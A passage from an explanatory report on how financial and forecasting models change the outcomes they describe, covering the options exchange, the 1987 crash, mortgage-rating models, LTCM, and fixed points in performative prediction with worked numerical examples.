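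A century separates the two samples, and the earlier one includes the financial crisis of 1873, so Mixon looked for the moment of change in the record of one company, McDonald's, from 1971 to 1990. Implied volatility exceeded actual volatility by 16.2 percentage points on average before the Chicago exchange opened and by 1.2 points afterwards. He saw no comparable break when Texas Instruments advertised a calculator that could compute the formula. There was some sign of a drop when regulators relaxed the margin rule for market makers, but the share price was just then settling after a fall of more than 40%, so he allows that the timing may have been a coincidence. He concludes that the exchange was the main cause of the fall in option prices and that the formula played a smaller part.

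The exchange could have brought prices down without any formula. In the old market, a few wealthy dealers sold options to small customers, who could buy but not sell. An exchange lets many more people sell, and competition between them lowers the price. Mixon nevertheless infers Barnesian performativity from the fact that prices dropped towards the formula's as soon as the exchange opened. The drop is Barnesian only if people's use of the formula helped to cause it, and his evidence doesn't establish that, because the exchange opened within weeks of the formula's publication. The two could have worked together. For example, the formula gave Gladstein's firm a reason to sell options, and the exchange gave it somewhere to sell them.

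Mixon's account of a prompt change is also hard to reconcile with Galai's finding. If prices had moved into line with the model as soon as the exchange opened, Galai should not have found larger errors in its first six months than Black and Scholes had found in New York. Gladstein's opening-day prices are also evidence against a prompt change, and Scholes recalled that prices on the exchange were out of line at first.

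Several features of the McDonald's record may explain the conflict. The figure of 1.2 points is an average over some 17 years, in which months of overpriced options can cancel months of underpriced ones, so it is weak evidence about the summer of 1973. The earlier figures come from calls that dealers advertised in newspapers and the later ones from reported exchange prices, so some of the drop may reflect the difference between a dealer's asking price and an open-market price. McDonald's was also only one of the 16 companies whose options the exchange first listed. Both findings could be right, since options can be fairly priced on average while particular contracts are badly mispriced, but Galai's is the better guide to the exchange as a whole in its first months.

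If the errors were still large in late 1973 and small by August 1976, most of the improvement in fit came after the exchange opened, while traders were adopting Black's sheets. The opening of the exchange alone does not easily explain this delay. However, the exchange was also growing in those years, and fixed commissions ended partway through them, so the delay does not show that the formula caused the improvement.

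### Share prices never followed the model

Brisset (2017) raises a different objection in *On Performativity*. He argues that MacKenzie and Millo's conclusion is not completely correct, because the model never became self-fulfilling. He takes the crash of October 1987, when shares fell further in a day than the model could plausibly allow, as proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind the model.

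The crash counts against the model's account of share prices, and MacKenzie agrees that the log-normal assumption, unlike some of the others, did not become more accurate. The mechanism that MacKenzie and Millo describe would not have made it more accurate, because a spreader who sells one option and buys another does not affect whether a company's shares jump on bad news.

Option prices, however, could move towards the model while share prices did not, and that would be enough for Barnesian performativity. Brisset's point is stronger as a warning about how to interpret the good fit. The flat line showed that traders were all using one volatility for each share and expiry date. Rubinstein's test gave no information about whether shares really had a single steady volatility, though the flat line was easy to read as a sign that they did. Gastineau had objected in 1975 that large share price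 movements happen far more often than the model allows, and a later improvement in the fit of option prices did not answer this objection.

### Did traders simply learn the right price?

The remaining explanation is that the formula was correct and traders took a few years to learn it. There is good evidence that the old prices were too high for anyone who could hedge. Before Black and Scholes published, Thorp and his colleague Sheen Kassouf combined options with shares in proportions similar to the formula's, and they regularly earned far more than the riskless rate.

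It is hard to decide which price was right. An option's value to a seller depends on what it costs to hedge, and in 1970 most sellers faced high commissions and penalties for short selling. The higher price may have been reasonable for them then and become unreasonable as those costs fell. If so, the right price was falling while traders learned it, and the formula contributed to the fall by bringing more trade to the exchange. Gastineau would have said that even the later price was too low, because the model left out large jumps in the stock price.

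MacKenzie's main evidence that traders did not simply learn what options were worth is the change in prices after the 1987 crash. A story from San Francisco is more direct evidence. Options trading began at the Pacific Stock Exchange there in April 1976, and Rubinstein became a trader. He told MacKenzie that he walked up to the busiest group of options traders, compared the screen of market prices with one of Black's sheets, and found that the two were identical. "I said to myself, 'academics have triumphed'". The formula needs an estimate of volatility to give an option's price, and the sheet used Black's own estimates. Traders who had learned the value of options for themselves would have arrived at prices near Black's, some a little higher and some a little lower, so identical prices must have come from the sheet.

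This is one man's memory of one trading crowd, 24 years later, and MacKenzie says that so close a match was unusual. But it is the closest the record comes to direct evidence that the formula affected prices. It shows that prices matched the formula because traders had looked them up, which none of the statistical tests can show.

Barnesian performativity is the most likely explanation for the flat line. The sheets were widely used, spreading was profitable precisely where the line was not flat, and the line was nearly flat by 1976. But MacKenzie calls the evidence for spreading's effect "only circumstantial", and showing that the people who narrowed the gaps were using the formula would require records of who was trading. The case is weaker for the fall in the general level of prices, because the formula and the exchange probably both contributed and no one has separated their effects. The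 Pacific exchange might have provided a comparison, but its traders were already relying on Black's sheets.

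## Counterperformativity: the 1987 crash and other cases

Spreaders moved option prices towards the Black-Scholes-Merton formula by trading on the differences between market prices and the formula's prices. Other investors used the same mathematics to protect their shareholdings, and in October 1987 their trading may have deepened a fall in share prices that is practically impossible under the model. In *Counterperformativity* (New Left Review, 2018), the literary theorist Alice Bamford and MacKenzie use this as their first example of a model whose use undermines its own assumptions. They distinguish such cases from ordinary failures, in which a model is wrong for reasons unrelated to its use.

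### Copying a put option

A put option gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a set price. An investor who owns a $100 share and a put with a strike price of $100 cannot end up with less than $100, but puts are expensive. In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that investors could copy a put by trading the underlying shares, much as Black, Scholes and Merton copied a call. Leland later set up a firm, with Rubinstein as one of the partners, to sell the idea to pension funds and other large investors under the name portfolio insurance.

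Suppose a share costs $100 and will rise or fall by $10 in each of two periods, so that it ends at $120, $100 or $80. The interest rate is zero. An investor wants to end with the value of one share or $100, whichever is greater. She needs $105 at the start, which she splits between half a share and $55 in cash. If the price rises to $110, she spends the $55 on another half share, and her full share ends at $120 or $100. If the price falls to $90, she sells her half share for $45, so she has $100 in cash whatever the price does next.

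The extra $5 is the cost of the protection, which she pays through her trades. If the price rises to $110 and returns to $100, she loses $5 on the half share she bought at $110. If it falls to $90 and returns to $100, she has sold half a share for $5 less than it is now worth.

Her rule is to buy after a rise and sell after a fall. This is harmless if she is the only one following it, because someone will buy her half share at $90. But if thousands of investors try to sell at $90 together, the price might fall to $80 before they find buyers. Her half share then sells for $40, leaving her with $95, so the insurance has failed. The price has also fallen $20 in a period when the model allowed a fall of only $10. Traders call this kind of spiral a gamma trap, after the Greek letter for the rate at which a hedge has to change as the price moves.

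According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which Ronald Reagan appointed to investigate the crash, portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion of shares by October 1987, after growing more than fourfold that year. Pension fund managers who adopted it typically put more of their money into shares because they expected to be able to sell quickly, which helped push the market up. The market seemed able to absorb their sales because they had never all needed to sell at once. The Task Force called this an "illusion of liquidity". In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of its staff says the problem was that firms had sold the strategy to too many investors.

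### The crash

Two pieces of news started the fall on Wednesday 14 October. The US trade deficit was about $1.5 billion larger than financial markets had expected, which pushed up interest rates. Members of a congressional committee also proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers, which lowered the share prices of expected takeover targets. Portfolio insurers then began to sell, mostly using S&P 500 index futures because they were quick and cheap to trade. They sold $530 million of these futures on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday.

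A typical insurance formula required an investor to sell at least a fifth of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market, so portfolio insurers should have sold at least $12 billion of shares by Friday evening, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that the insurers had more to sell, and some sold first in the hope of buying back more cheaply.

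On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. The S&P 500 index fell about 20% and its futures fell 29%. The Task Force found that portfolio insurers sold 34,500 futures contracts that day, worth $4 billion, which was over 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers. Three insurers accounted for $2.8 billion of this. In the stock market, three insurers' programs sold just under $2 billion more, most of it for one institution, in 13 batches of almost $100 million each.

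The insurers would have sold much more if they had followed their formulas, which required sales of $20–30 billion over a few days. Leland recalled his firm's futures trader warning that prices would "go to zero" if he tried to make all the required sales. The protection failed when clients needed it, but the crash would probably have been worse if the insurers had carried out their strategy in full.

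Jackwerth and Rubinstein (1996), in *Recovering Probability Distributions from Option Prices*, put the probability of the 29% fall in the futures at 10⁻¹⁶⁰ if the Black-Scholes-Merton model were true. With volatility at 20% a year, a typical day's move is a little over 1%, and the fall was about 27 times that. Under the model, even a market open every day since the universe began, about 5 × 10¹² days, would almost certainly never have had such a fall.

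The crash also nearly broke the system for settling trades. After each day's trading, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange collected money from traders who had lost on futures and paid it to those who had gained. MacKenzie reports that the sum was usually about $120 million, but about twenty times as much on Monday night. By morning the exchange was still $400 million short. Three minutes before the first markets were due to open, a bank agreed by telephone to cover the gap. Banks were also refusing to lend to securities firms at risk of failing, which could have forced those firms to dump their shares and fail. MacKenzie compares this to Merton's bank run, with the whole financial system in the place of Millingville's bank. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, stopped the run by promising money to the markets and pressing bankers to keep lending.

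### How much of it was the insurers' doing?

The insurers' sales on Monday came to about $6 billion, while the specialists, the firms that kept trading going on the New York Stock Exchange, began the day with no more than about $3 billion to spend on shares. Among the large institutions whose trades the Task Force could trace, insurers sold $1.3 billion more stock than they bought that day, about three times the net sales of the next group. Sceptics can point out that $6 billion was only 0.2% of the value of American shares, which was more than $3 trillion, but most shareholders were not waiting to buy on a day's notice.

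The closest thing to an experiment came on Tuesday, when the Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading at 12:15 p.m., shutting most of the insurers out. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But the halt also kept investors from buying futures instead of shares, and they no longer saw a futures price far below the price of the shares, which had been frightening buyers away. The episode is good evidence that something in the futures market was pulling share prices down, but it doesn't separate the effect of the insurers' selling from that of the alarm over the gap between the two prices.

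The final report of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988) examined a more specific claim, the "cascade theory", in which hedgers sell futures, other traders buy the cheap futures and sell shares, and the lower share prices make the hedgers sell again. The CFTC wrote that its detailed survey of trading cast "substantial doubt" on this explanation of Monday morning. The largest index arbitrage trades, which link the two markets in this way, made up about 6% of the New York Stock Exchange's volume that day, compared with 11% on the previous Friday. The CFTC had some interest in the answer because it regulated the futures exchanges that many people blamed, but the Task Force's timeline partly supports its conclusion. Futures seemed to be falling ahead of shares that morning partly because many shares had not yet started trading, so the index was still using their prices from Friday.

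The cascade theory fits the early afternoon better. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2 p.m. insurers sold about $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of shares, and the Dow fell almost 9%, although rumours that the stock exchange might close also unsettled investors. The theory fits the end of the day badly, because almost 300 points of the Dow's 508-point fall came in the last hour and a quarter, after delays in the exchange's order system had driven many arbitrageurs away and so broken the loop. The Task Force blames this late fall on a lack of buyers, since futures had become so cheap that shares looked expensive.

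London's market had also fallen 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened. Some of the shares sold there were American, but the size of the fall suggests that many investors who weren't following a formula also wanted to sell that day.

Bamford and MacKenzie concede that, even in retrospect, it is hard to be certain how much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash. The insurers probably made a large fall considerably larger, which is enough to make the episode counterperformative. But the fall's probability under the model, 10⁻¹⁶⁰, is a poor measure of how counterperformative it was. If the insurers caused half of the fall in the futures, the other half would still have had a probability of about 10⁻³⁵. In 1929, long before the formula existed, the Dow fell 12.8% one day and 11.7% the next. Share prices had never followed the model closely, as Brisset argued from the crash itself,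 and the insurers made them depart from it further.

### The skew that stayed

After the crash, option prices stopped fitting the model too. Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, took pairs of S&P 500 calls with four to seven months to run, one with a strike price about 9% below the index and the other about 9% above it. He measured the error in each pair as he had in his earlier test. If the formula is right, at least one of the two options must be mispriced by the amount of this error, whatever the true volatility. The table gives the median error for each year from April 1986 to August 1992, based on one measurement per trading day.

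| Year | Error that no choice of volatility could remove |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.7% |
| 1987 | 1.6% |
| 1988 | 7.0% |
| 1989 | 7.7% |
| 1990 | 11.2% |
| 1991 | 13.1% |
| 1992 | 15.3% |

In 1986 implied volatility fell only from about 18.5% to 17% between the low strike price and the high one, so the line was nearly flat. In 1992 it fell from about 19% to 12.5%. Investors were now paying much more for options that would protect them against a crash. Rubinstein called this "crash-o-phobia". Jackwerth and Rubinstein later calculated that these prices implied a probability 10 times as high as the model's for a fall of about 36% in a year, and 100 times as high for a fall of about 46%. These probabilities combine investors' estimates of the risk with how much they are willing to pay to avoid it, so they do not mean that investors thought such a crash was 100 times as likely.

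Bamford and MacKenzie say that the flat lines have not come back, and they count this among the effects of the model's use. Their argument depends on portfolio insurance having made the crash worse and on the crash having changed how traders priced options. The second step is plausible, but the timing doesn't fit it perfectly. The typical error doubled in 1987, although about four-fifths of that year's trading days came before the crash, so the line may already have started to tilt. The error then grew every year until 1992, so traders did not simply revise their view of crashes once.

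After 1987, traders could still make the trade that had once kept the line flat, by selling options with low strike prices and buying those with high ones. If the formula had remained right, anyone could have made large profits this way. Rubinstein did not test this strategy, because he assumed that an efficient market would not leave such profits available. Traders also had reason to hesitate because implied volatilities typically tripled or quadrupled in the week of the crash, and anyone who had sold cheap puts faced ruinous losses. Spreaders would no longer treat a low-strike option as overpriced merely because the formula gave it a lower value.

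Traders who had honestly judged the risk of a crash to be negligible would also have changed their prices after living through one. This weakens MacKenzie's use of the skew as evidence that traders before 1987 had not simply learned the right price.

### Gaming the mortgage models

A model's users can also undermine it by looking for what it misses. Bamford and MacKenzie call this mechanism, their second, gaming, and find it in the mortgage securities behind the banking crisis of 2007–08. A mortgage-backed security pays its owners from the repayments on thousands of home loans. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, pays its owners from a pool of bonds or other debts, and by 2006 many CDOs contained pieces of mortgage-backed securities. Credit-rating agencies used mathematical models to grade these products. Many pension funds and other institutions could buy only products with good grades,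 and regulators used the grades to decide how much shareholders' money a bank needed to absorb losses.

The rating agencies published their models and let the firms that built the securities download them as software. A firm could test different pools of loans until it found the one with the highest interest payments that would still earn the grade it wanted. Two people told MacKenzie that they had helped build systems that did this automatically.

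An invented example shows why this makes the model less accurate. Suppose a rating model uses only borrowers' credit scores and assumes that 2% of borrowers with a certain score will default. In fact, 2% of those who have proved their income default, and 8% of those who have not. Lenders know this and charge the second group more interest. A pool drawn evenly from both groups would have a default rate of 5%. A firm seeking the highest interest will fill its pool with the second group, which raises the default rate to 8% but leaves the grade unchanged. The model was too optimistic from the start, but reliance on its grades doubled the error from 3 percentage points to 6.

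Default rates on subprime mortgage securities turned out to be around a hundred times higher than the rating agency Standard & Poor's had assumed in its 2006 model for CDOs. Bamford and MacKenzie think the assumptions were defensible given what had happened before house prices fell, and they blame the gap on securities that the model had made it possible to build.

Gaming cannot have been the whole cause, because falling house prices would have raised defaults even among loans that nobody had chosen for their yield. The fall in prices was itself partly connected to the models, because easy sales of highly rated securities encouraged the reckless lending that had inflated prices. Bamford and MacKenzie don't estimate how many defaults came from each cause. Their strongest evidence for the mechanism is that the software was public, the people building the securities had an incentive to exploit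 it, and some of them have described doing so. The use of the rating models was therefore a cause of their failure, but how large a cause is unknown. The Gaussian copula, a formula that banks and agencies used to estimate how likely borrowers are to default together, is often blamed and did have flaws, but a flaw that existed before anyone used the model is not counterperformative.

### Copying Long-Term Capital Management

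Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund whose partners included Scholes and Robert C. Merton. It looked for pairs of similar assets whose prices had drifted apart, bought the cheaper one, and borrowed and sold the more expensive one. Suppose two bonds will each pay $100 next year, but one costs $97 and the other $98. A fund that buys the first and sells the second makes $1 for certain if it can wait a year. If it has only $2 of its own money behind the trade and the gap widens to $3 in the meantime, it loses the $2 and its lenders will make it close the trade, even though the same trade opened at that point would make $3.

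Long-Term Capital Management's early success led banks and other funds to take similar positions. Their buying narrowed the gaps, which earned everyone money and made the approach look sound. It also left many firms holding the same assets with borrowed money, and they would have to sell them at the same time. In August 1998 Russia stopped paying some of its debts. Firms that had lost money there sold their other holdings to raise cash, the gaps widened, and the fund lost 44% of its capital in a month. In September fourteen banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse. MacKenzie describes the crisis as the beginning of an unravelling of the web of contracts linking the largest financial firms. He attributes the fund's losses mainly to imitation, not to blind faith in models.

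The option formula preceded this failure but did little to cause it. The damage came from so many firms holding the same trades, which a firm could copy without knowing or sharing the mathematics behind them. The case is closer to counterperformativity if the model in question is the fund's estimate of its own risk. That estimate relied on how prices had moved when fewer firms held these positions, so imitation made it less reliable. Even if the fund had calculated every price correctly, the copying would have made the gaps more likely to widen together.

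### Using a model to make it false

The Options Clearing Corporation stands between the buyer and the seller of every option traded on an American exchange, and if it failed, organised options trading would stop. It protects itself by requiring firms to deposit money, called margin, in proportion to their potential losses, as estimated by a statistical model. After the 1987 crash, its staff spent three nights in the office, and the Federal Reserve had to step in to keep the corporation's largest member firm from going bankrupt.

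The corporation saw that margin based on the bell curve could make a crisis worse. Suppose it estimates a share's volatility from the last 100 days, when the price moved by 1% each day. If a 20% fall replaces one of those days, the estimate more than doubles, from 1% a day to about 2.2%, and so does the margin. Traders who have just lost money must find more cash overnight, and some will have to sell, which moves prices again. An interviewee who had worked there described this to MacKenzie as "a secondary feedback effect that adds to the volatility".

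The corporation replaced the bell curve with a family of distributions named after Paul Lévy, which his student, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, had championed in the 1960s. A number called alpha sets how common extreme events are. When alpha is 2, the distribution is the bell curve, and when it is lower, very large moves are much more frequent. The corporation's statisticians settled on about 1.65, which makes a 20% fall rare but not astonishing. A single fall of that size therefore barely changes the estimates, and margin does not jump.

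Bamford and MacKenzie call this deliberate counterperformativity. The corporation used a model in which catastrophes are fairly common in order to make real ones rarer. A flood warning that leads a town to raise its levee works in a similar way, but the town needs to act on it only once, while the corporation built its precaution into a daily calculation. The evidence here concerns the corporation's intentions. Bamford and MacKenzie don't compare crises before and after the change, and a calm market would not show that the precaution worked, because the market might have been calm without it.

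### Could any outcome count against the idea?

MacKenzie's classification has a category for every outcome, whether prices move towards a model's predictions, away from them or not at all, so critics can fairly ask what result could contradict it.

The terms "performativity" and "counterperformativity" are not predictions, just as "rise" and "fall" are not predictions about tomorrow's share prices. But particular claims that use them can be wrong. Trading records showing that portfolio insurers sold little, or bought on balance, would have refuted the claim that portfolio insurance made the 1987 crash worse. The CFTC used data on who traded when to dispute part of that claim, which would have been pointless if no data could count against it.

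People can often work out the direction of the effect beforehand, too, by looking at how traders use the formula. A spreader sells an option because it costs more than the formula's value, which pushes its price towards that value. A portfolio insurer uses the same formula but sells shares because they have fallen, which makes large falls larger. Some people worked this out in time to act. Traders sold ahead of the insurers on the Friday before the crash, and the Options Clearing Corporation changed its model to avoid a spiral that it had reasoned about but not observed.

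Bamford and MacKenzie undercut this defence at the end of their article by calling the way a model changes the world "inherently unpredictable". If that were so, nobody could apply the label until afterwards, and the critics would be right. But the article's cases suggest that anyone who knew the trading rule could have predicted the direction of the effect, though not its date or size.

The objection has more force against broader uses of the word. In *The modes of performativity* (2025), Unal, Polillo and colleagues, including MacKenzie, examined 6,741 publications and found that the concept's popularity had made it fragmented and incoherent. They propose a definition that covers any act of describing devices, people, representations or networks that affects one or more of them. Almost every description that anyone reads affects somebody, so it is hard to imagine a case the definition would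 exclude. MacKenzie's older test is much narrower because it covers only cases in which people's use of a model made a process resemble the model more closely or less closely.

The arguments about the lasting skew and the mortgage defaults depend most on hindsight, because both start from a known failure and work back to the model. A claim of counterperformativity is stronger if someone can say in advance who will use the model, how they will respond to a given result, and which measurable quantity their actions will move. Portfolio insurance met that standard by the Friday before the crash, when the formulas showed roughly how much the insurers still had to sell.

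## When a forecast can come true, and when it fails suddenly

The traders who sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987 had worked out how other people would respond to a fall in prices. A forecaster can likewise try to work out how people will respond to a forecast, and publish a figure that allows for their response. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could do this for the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what businesses did, which would make the forecast wrong.

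Two papers answered him in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* considered prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon considered elections, in which voters may move toward the candidate who leads the polls or the one who trails. Both concluded that, under fairly mild conditions, at least one forecast will still be right after people have read it and acted on it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point.

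### Finding a fixed point

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the machine-learning research, explain Simon's argument with a pencil and a square. The bottom edge of the square shows every possible forecast from 0 to 1, and the left edge shows every possible outcome. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the outcome equals the forecast. A point on the left edge marks the outcome that would follow a forecast of 0, and a point on the right edge marks the outcome that would follow a forecast of 1. A line joining these points shows the outcome that would follow each forecast in between, and it must touch the diagonal unless the pencil leaves the square or lifts off the paper. Wherever the line touches the diagonal, the forecast comes true.

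The argument requires outcomes to have an upper and a lower limit, which keeps the pencil inside the square. It also requires the response to be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast changes the outcome only slightly, so the pencil stays on the paper.

Suppose a consultant forecasts each year how many public charging points for electric cars will open in a city. The council will install 4,000 whatever the forecast, and private firms will install one for every two in the forecast, because they take a high forecast as a sign that more people will buy electric cars. If f is the forecast in thousands, the outcome in thousands is 4 + 0.5f. A forecast of 4,000 would be right if the consultant kept it private, but if the consultant publishes it, firms install 2,000 more and it turns out too low. A published forecast of 8,000 comes true, although only 4,000 would have opened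 without any forecast.

A consultant who knows nothing about the firms can still approach the forecast that comes true, 8, by publishing the previous year's outcome each year. The forecasts run 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and so on, and the error halves each year because the firms' response moves the outcome by half of any change in the forecast.

Without these rounds of correction, the correct forecast is much harder to find. If half the firms ignored the consultant, the outcome would be 4 + 0.25f, so a forecast of 8 would lead to 6 and the correct forecast would be about 5.3. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so may never find the correct one even though it exists. This matters for one-off events such as the arrival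 of human-level AI, where forecasters can revise their dates but have no earlier outcomes to guide the revisions.

A correct forecast can exist even when people's response works against it. Suppose firms avoid crowded markets. They would open 12,000 charging points if they expected no competition, but they open one fewer for every two in the forecast. If the forecast is f thousand, they open 12 − 0.5f thousand, so a forecast of 8,000 is again correct. A consultant who starts at 12,000 and publishes each year's outcome as the next forecast gives 12,000, 6,000, 9,000, 7,500 and 8,250. These forecasts are alternately too high and too low, but they get closer to 8,000 each time. Morgenstern was therefore wrong to think that such a reaction always makes the forecast wrong.

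This method of revision fails when the reaction is stronger, even though a correct forecast still exists. If the outcome is 20 − 1.5f, a forecast of 8 is correct, but a forecast of 9 leads to an outcome of 6.5, and using each outcome as the next forecast then gives 10.25 and about 4.6. Repeated revision settles on a fixed point only if a small change in the forecast near that point changes the outcome by a smaller amount, which means the slope of the response there is between −1 and 1.

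### When no single forecast is right

The flood warning from the start of this report can break the continuity condition. Suppose a town raises its levee only if engineers put the chance of a flood at 50% or more. The raised levee keeps the town dry, but without it the river floods the town. No forecast is right, because any forecast of 50% or more is followed by a dry week and any lower forecast by a flood. An engineer who revised the forecast to match each result would alternate between 0% and 100% forever. The engineers can avoid this by giving a conditional forecast of what the river will do if nobody raises the levee.

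The cosmologist John Barrow made this objection in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, writing that the theorem behind Simon's proof "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He is right mathematically, because a person either votes for a candidate or doesn't. How much this matters depends on how many people are choosing and how much they differ. If thousands of firms each have their own threshold for building, the total moves in small steps as the forecast rises, and some forecast will be wrong by no more than about one step. The town's single choice about its levee decides the whole outcome, so the engineers' forecast will be wrong by at least half.

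In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that, for an economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### Models that retrain on their own effects

A bank or a website makes a separate forecast for each customer, using a model trained on data from earlier customers. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea of a fixed point to this case by letting the distribution of the data, meaning how often each combination of customer and outcome occurs, depend on the model in use. If θ stands for the numbers that define a model, D(θ) is the distribution of the data people generate once that model is in use.

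Suppose that 70% of sports fans and 30% of other viewers would click on a certain video if a website showed it equally prominently to everyone. The website instead shows it more prominently to the people its model expects to click. For each percentage point by which the forecast for fans exceeds 50%, another 0.2% of fans click. For each point by which the forecast for other viewers falls below 50%, 0.2% fewer of them click. If the model is trained on the original data, its forecast for fans is 70%, but 74% of them click. After retraining on the new data, the forecast is 74%, and 74.8% click. With further retraining, the forecast approaches 75%, the point at which the forecast and the share of fans who click are equal.

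Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it fits the data people generate while it is in use at least as well as any other model does, so further retraining changes nothing. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when each model is judged on the data its own use produces.

In the example, these are different models. The stable model gives fans a 75% chance and has an average squared error of 0.1875. A model that gives them 83.3% has a slightly smaller error, 0.1833, even though only 76.7% of them click. Overstating the fans' interest makes their behaviour a little easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the overstatement adds. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) concludes more generally that the best forecast under squared error may be biased if people respond to it.

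Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call fitting existing data "learning" and changing the data to make them easier to fit "steering". They compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data an organisation collects while using a stable model give it no reason to switch. These data can't show how well a different model would have done in the conditions it would have created. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that, when people respond weakly, a stable model can even have the largest error of any model if each is judged in the conditions it creates.

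Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the model and the data respond weakly enough to each other. Let ε be the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, and let β/γ be the most that the best-fitting model can shift for each unit of change in the data. β measures how sensitive the training process is to the data, and γ measures how steeply the error rises as a model moves away from the best one. If ε × β/γ is below 1, each round of retraining moves the model by less than the round before. This product plays the same role as the slope of 0.5 in the charging-point example. If it is 1 or more, or if β or γ does not exist because the error function is too irregular or too flat, retraining never settles in some cases.

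Most markets contain many forecasters who respond to one another. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, show that stability depends on how much a disturbance grows as it passes round the whole network. Suppose one firm's model moves by twice any change in a second firm's, while the second moves by 0.3 of any change in the first. A disturbance that makes the round trip returns at 0.6 of its original size, so it dies out despite the strong link. Weak links can also add up. If six firms' models each move by a quarter of any change in each of the other five, an error they all share can grow by a quarter in every round. When the growth factor per round is below 1, retraining is certain to converge to a single stable point. Above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems in which losses accumulate steadily for a time under any learning method that uses only a firm's own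 information. Not every system above the threshold behaves this way, but convergence is no longer guaranteed.

### What a valid forecast leaves out

These guarantees assume that people's response changes smoothly with the forecast. Many organisations instead act on thresholds, as when a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some figure. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can cope even with the sudden jumps in response that thresholds cause.

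Success here means calibration: for example, the event should happen in 30% of the cases for which the forecast was 30%. Perdomo uses a stricter version that also applies within many groups of cases. The forecaster works through a long series of cases. Before each one, it weights its past errors, giving most weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts, and chooses the forecast at which the weighted errors cancel out. For later cases, it picks at random one of the rules it used during the series. The forecaster does not need to know how people respond, and a hundred times as many cases cuts the remaining error to about a tenth. The proof assumes that the response stays the same and that forecasts affect only the outcomes, not the mix of cases.

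Choosing the forecast at random gets around the problem created by the town's levee. Suppose the town faces the same decision many times, and each time the engineers toss a coin to decide whether to announce a 49.9% or a 50% chance of flooding. The town floods after every 49.9% forecast and stays dry after every 50% forecast, so it floods about half the time, and the forecasts are right on average. The forecasts will pass a test that treats 49.9% and 50% as practically the same, but a resident who knows the engineers' habit can predict every flood from the announcement.

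Forecasts can therefore pass such tests while carrying no information. Perdomo gives an example that fits a class of trainees whose results nearly always match what their instructor expects. If the instructor announces a chance of passing of 50% or less, the true chance is one percentage point higher, and if the instructor announces more than 50%, it is one point lower. An instructor who switches at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% will be calibrated, since half the trainees will pass. These forecasts are useless for telling who will pass, and their squared error is about 0.25, the largest possible in this example. If the instructor instead gave everyone a 100% chance, 99% would pass, and the squared error would be only 0.01.

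An instructor who gave everyone a 0% chance would do equally well on this measure, because 99% would fail. So a forecast can be "valid" without being informative, and no measure of accuracy shows whether the outcome a forecast helps produce is good. Perdomo adds that someone who saw only the forecasts and results might believe the forecaster was "just a great predictor" with no influence on the results.

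### How a self-confirming forecast collapses

If the slope is 0.5 and the council cuts its own programme from 4,000 charging points to 3,000, the self-confirming forecast falls from 8,000 to 6,000. The response doubles the effect of the cut. With a slope of 0.9, it would multiply the effect by ten, but a small cut would still have a limited effect. A small cut can destroy the whole market only if the response has a different shape.

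Suppose the council stops installing charging points, and each firm will build them only if it expects enough other firms to. Drivers won't buy electric cars until they can charge them anywhere, so a few isolated charging points would stand idle. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a road because they expect a jam are hermits. Among trackers, if everybody believes a forecast, it can come true even if nobody could have predicted the outcome correctly in private.

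Let the outcome be G·f²/(f² + 25), where f is the forecast and G is the most the firms could build however high the forecast, both in thousands. A low forecast attracts hardly anyone. A forecast of 5 leads firms to build half of G, and beyond that the response levels off as firms run out of electricians and credit.

When G is 12, three forecasts come true: 0, about 2.7 and about 9.3. The middle one is a tipping point. If the forecast is repeatedly revised to match the outcome it produces, a forecast of 4 leads to 4.7, then 5.6, and eventually about 9.3, while a forecast of 2 leads to 1.7, then 1.2, and eventually 0. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) makes the general point that when forecasters revise step by step in this way, their first forecast determines which fixed point they reach.

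Now let borrowing gradually become more expensive, so that G falls.

| Most that firms could build (G) | Upper self-confirming forecast | Tipping point | Share of a small error left after one revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 45% |
| 11 | 7.8 | 3.2 | 58% |
| 10.2 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 80% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Below 10 | None | None | – |

As G falls, the upper forecast and the tipping point move towards each other, and they meet at 5 when G is 10. When G is below 10, the only forecast that can come true is zero. *Feedback percolation on complex networks* (2026), a physics study, describes the same kind of event. A stable state can vanish suddenly when the slope of the response reaches 1.

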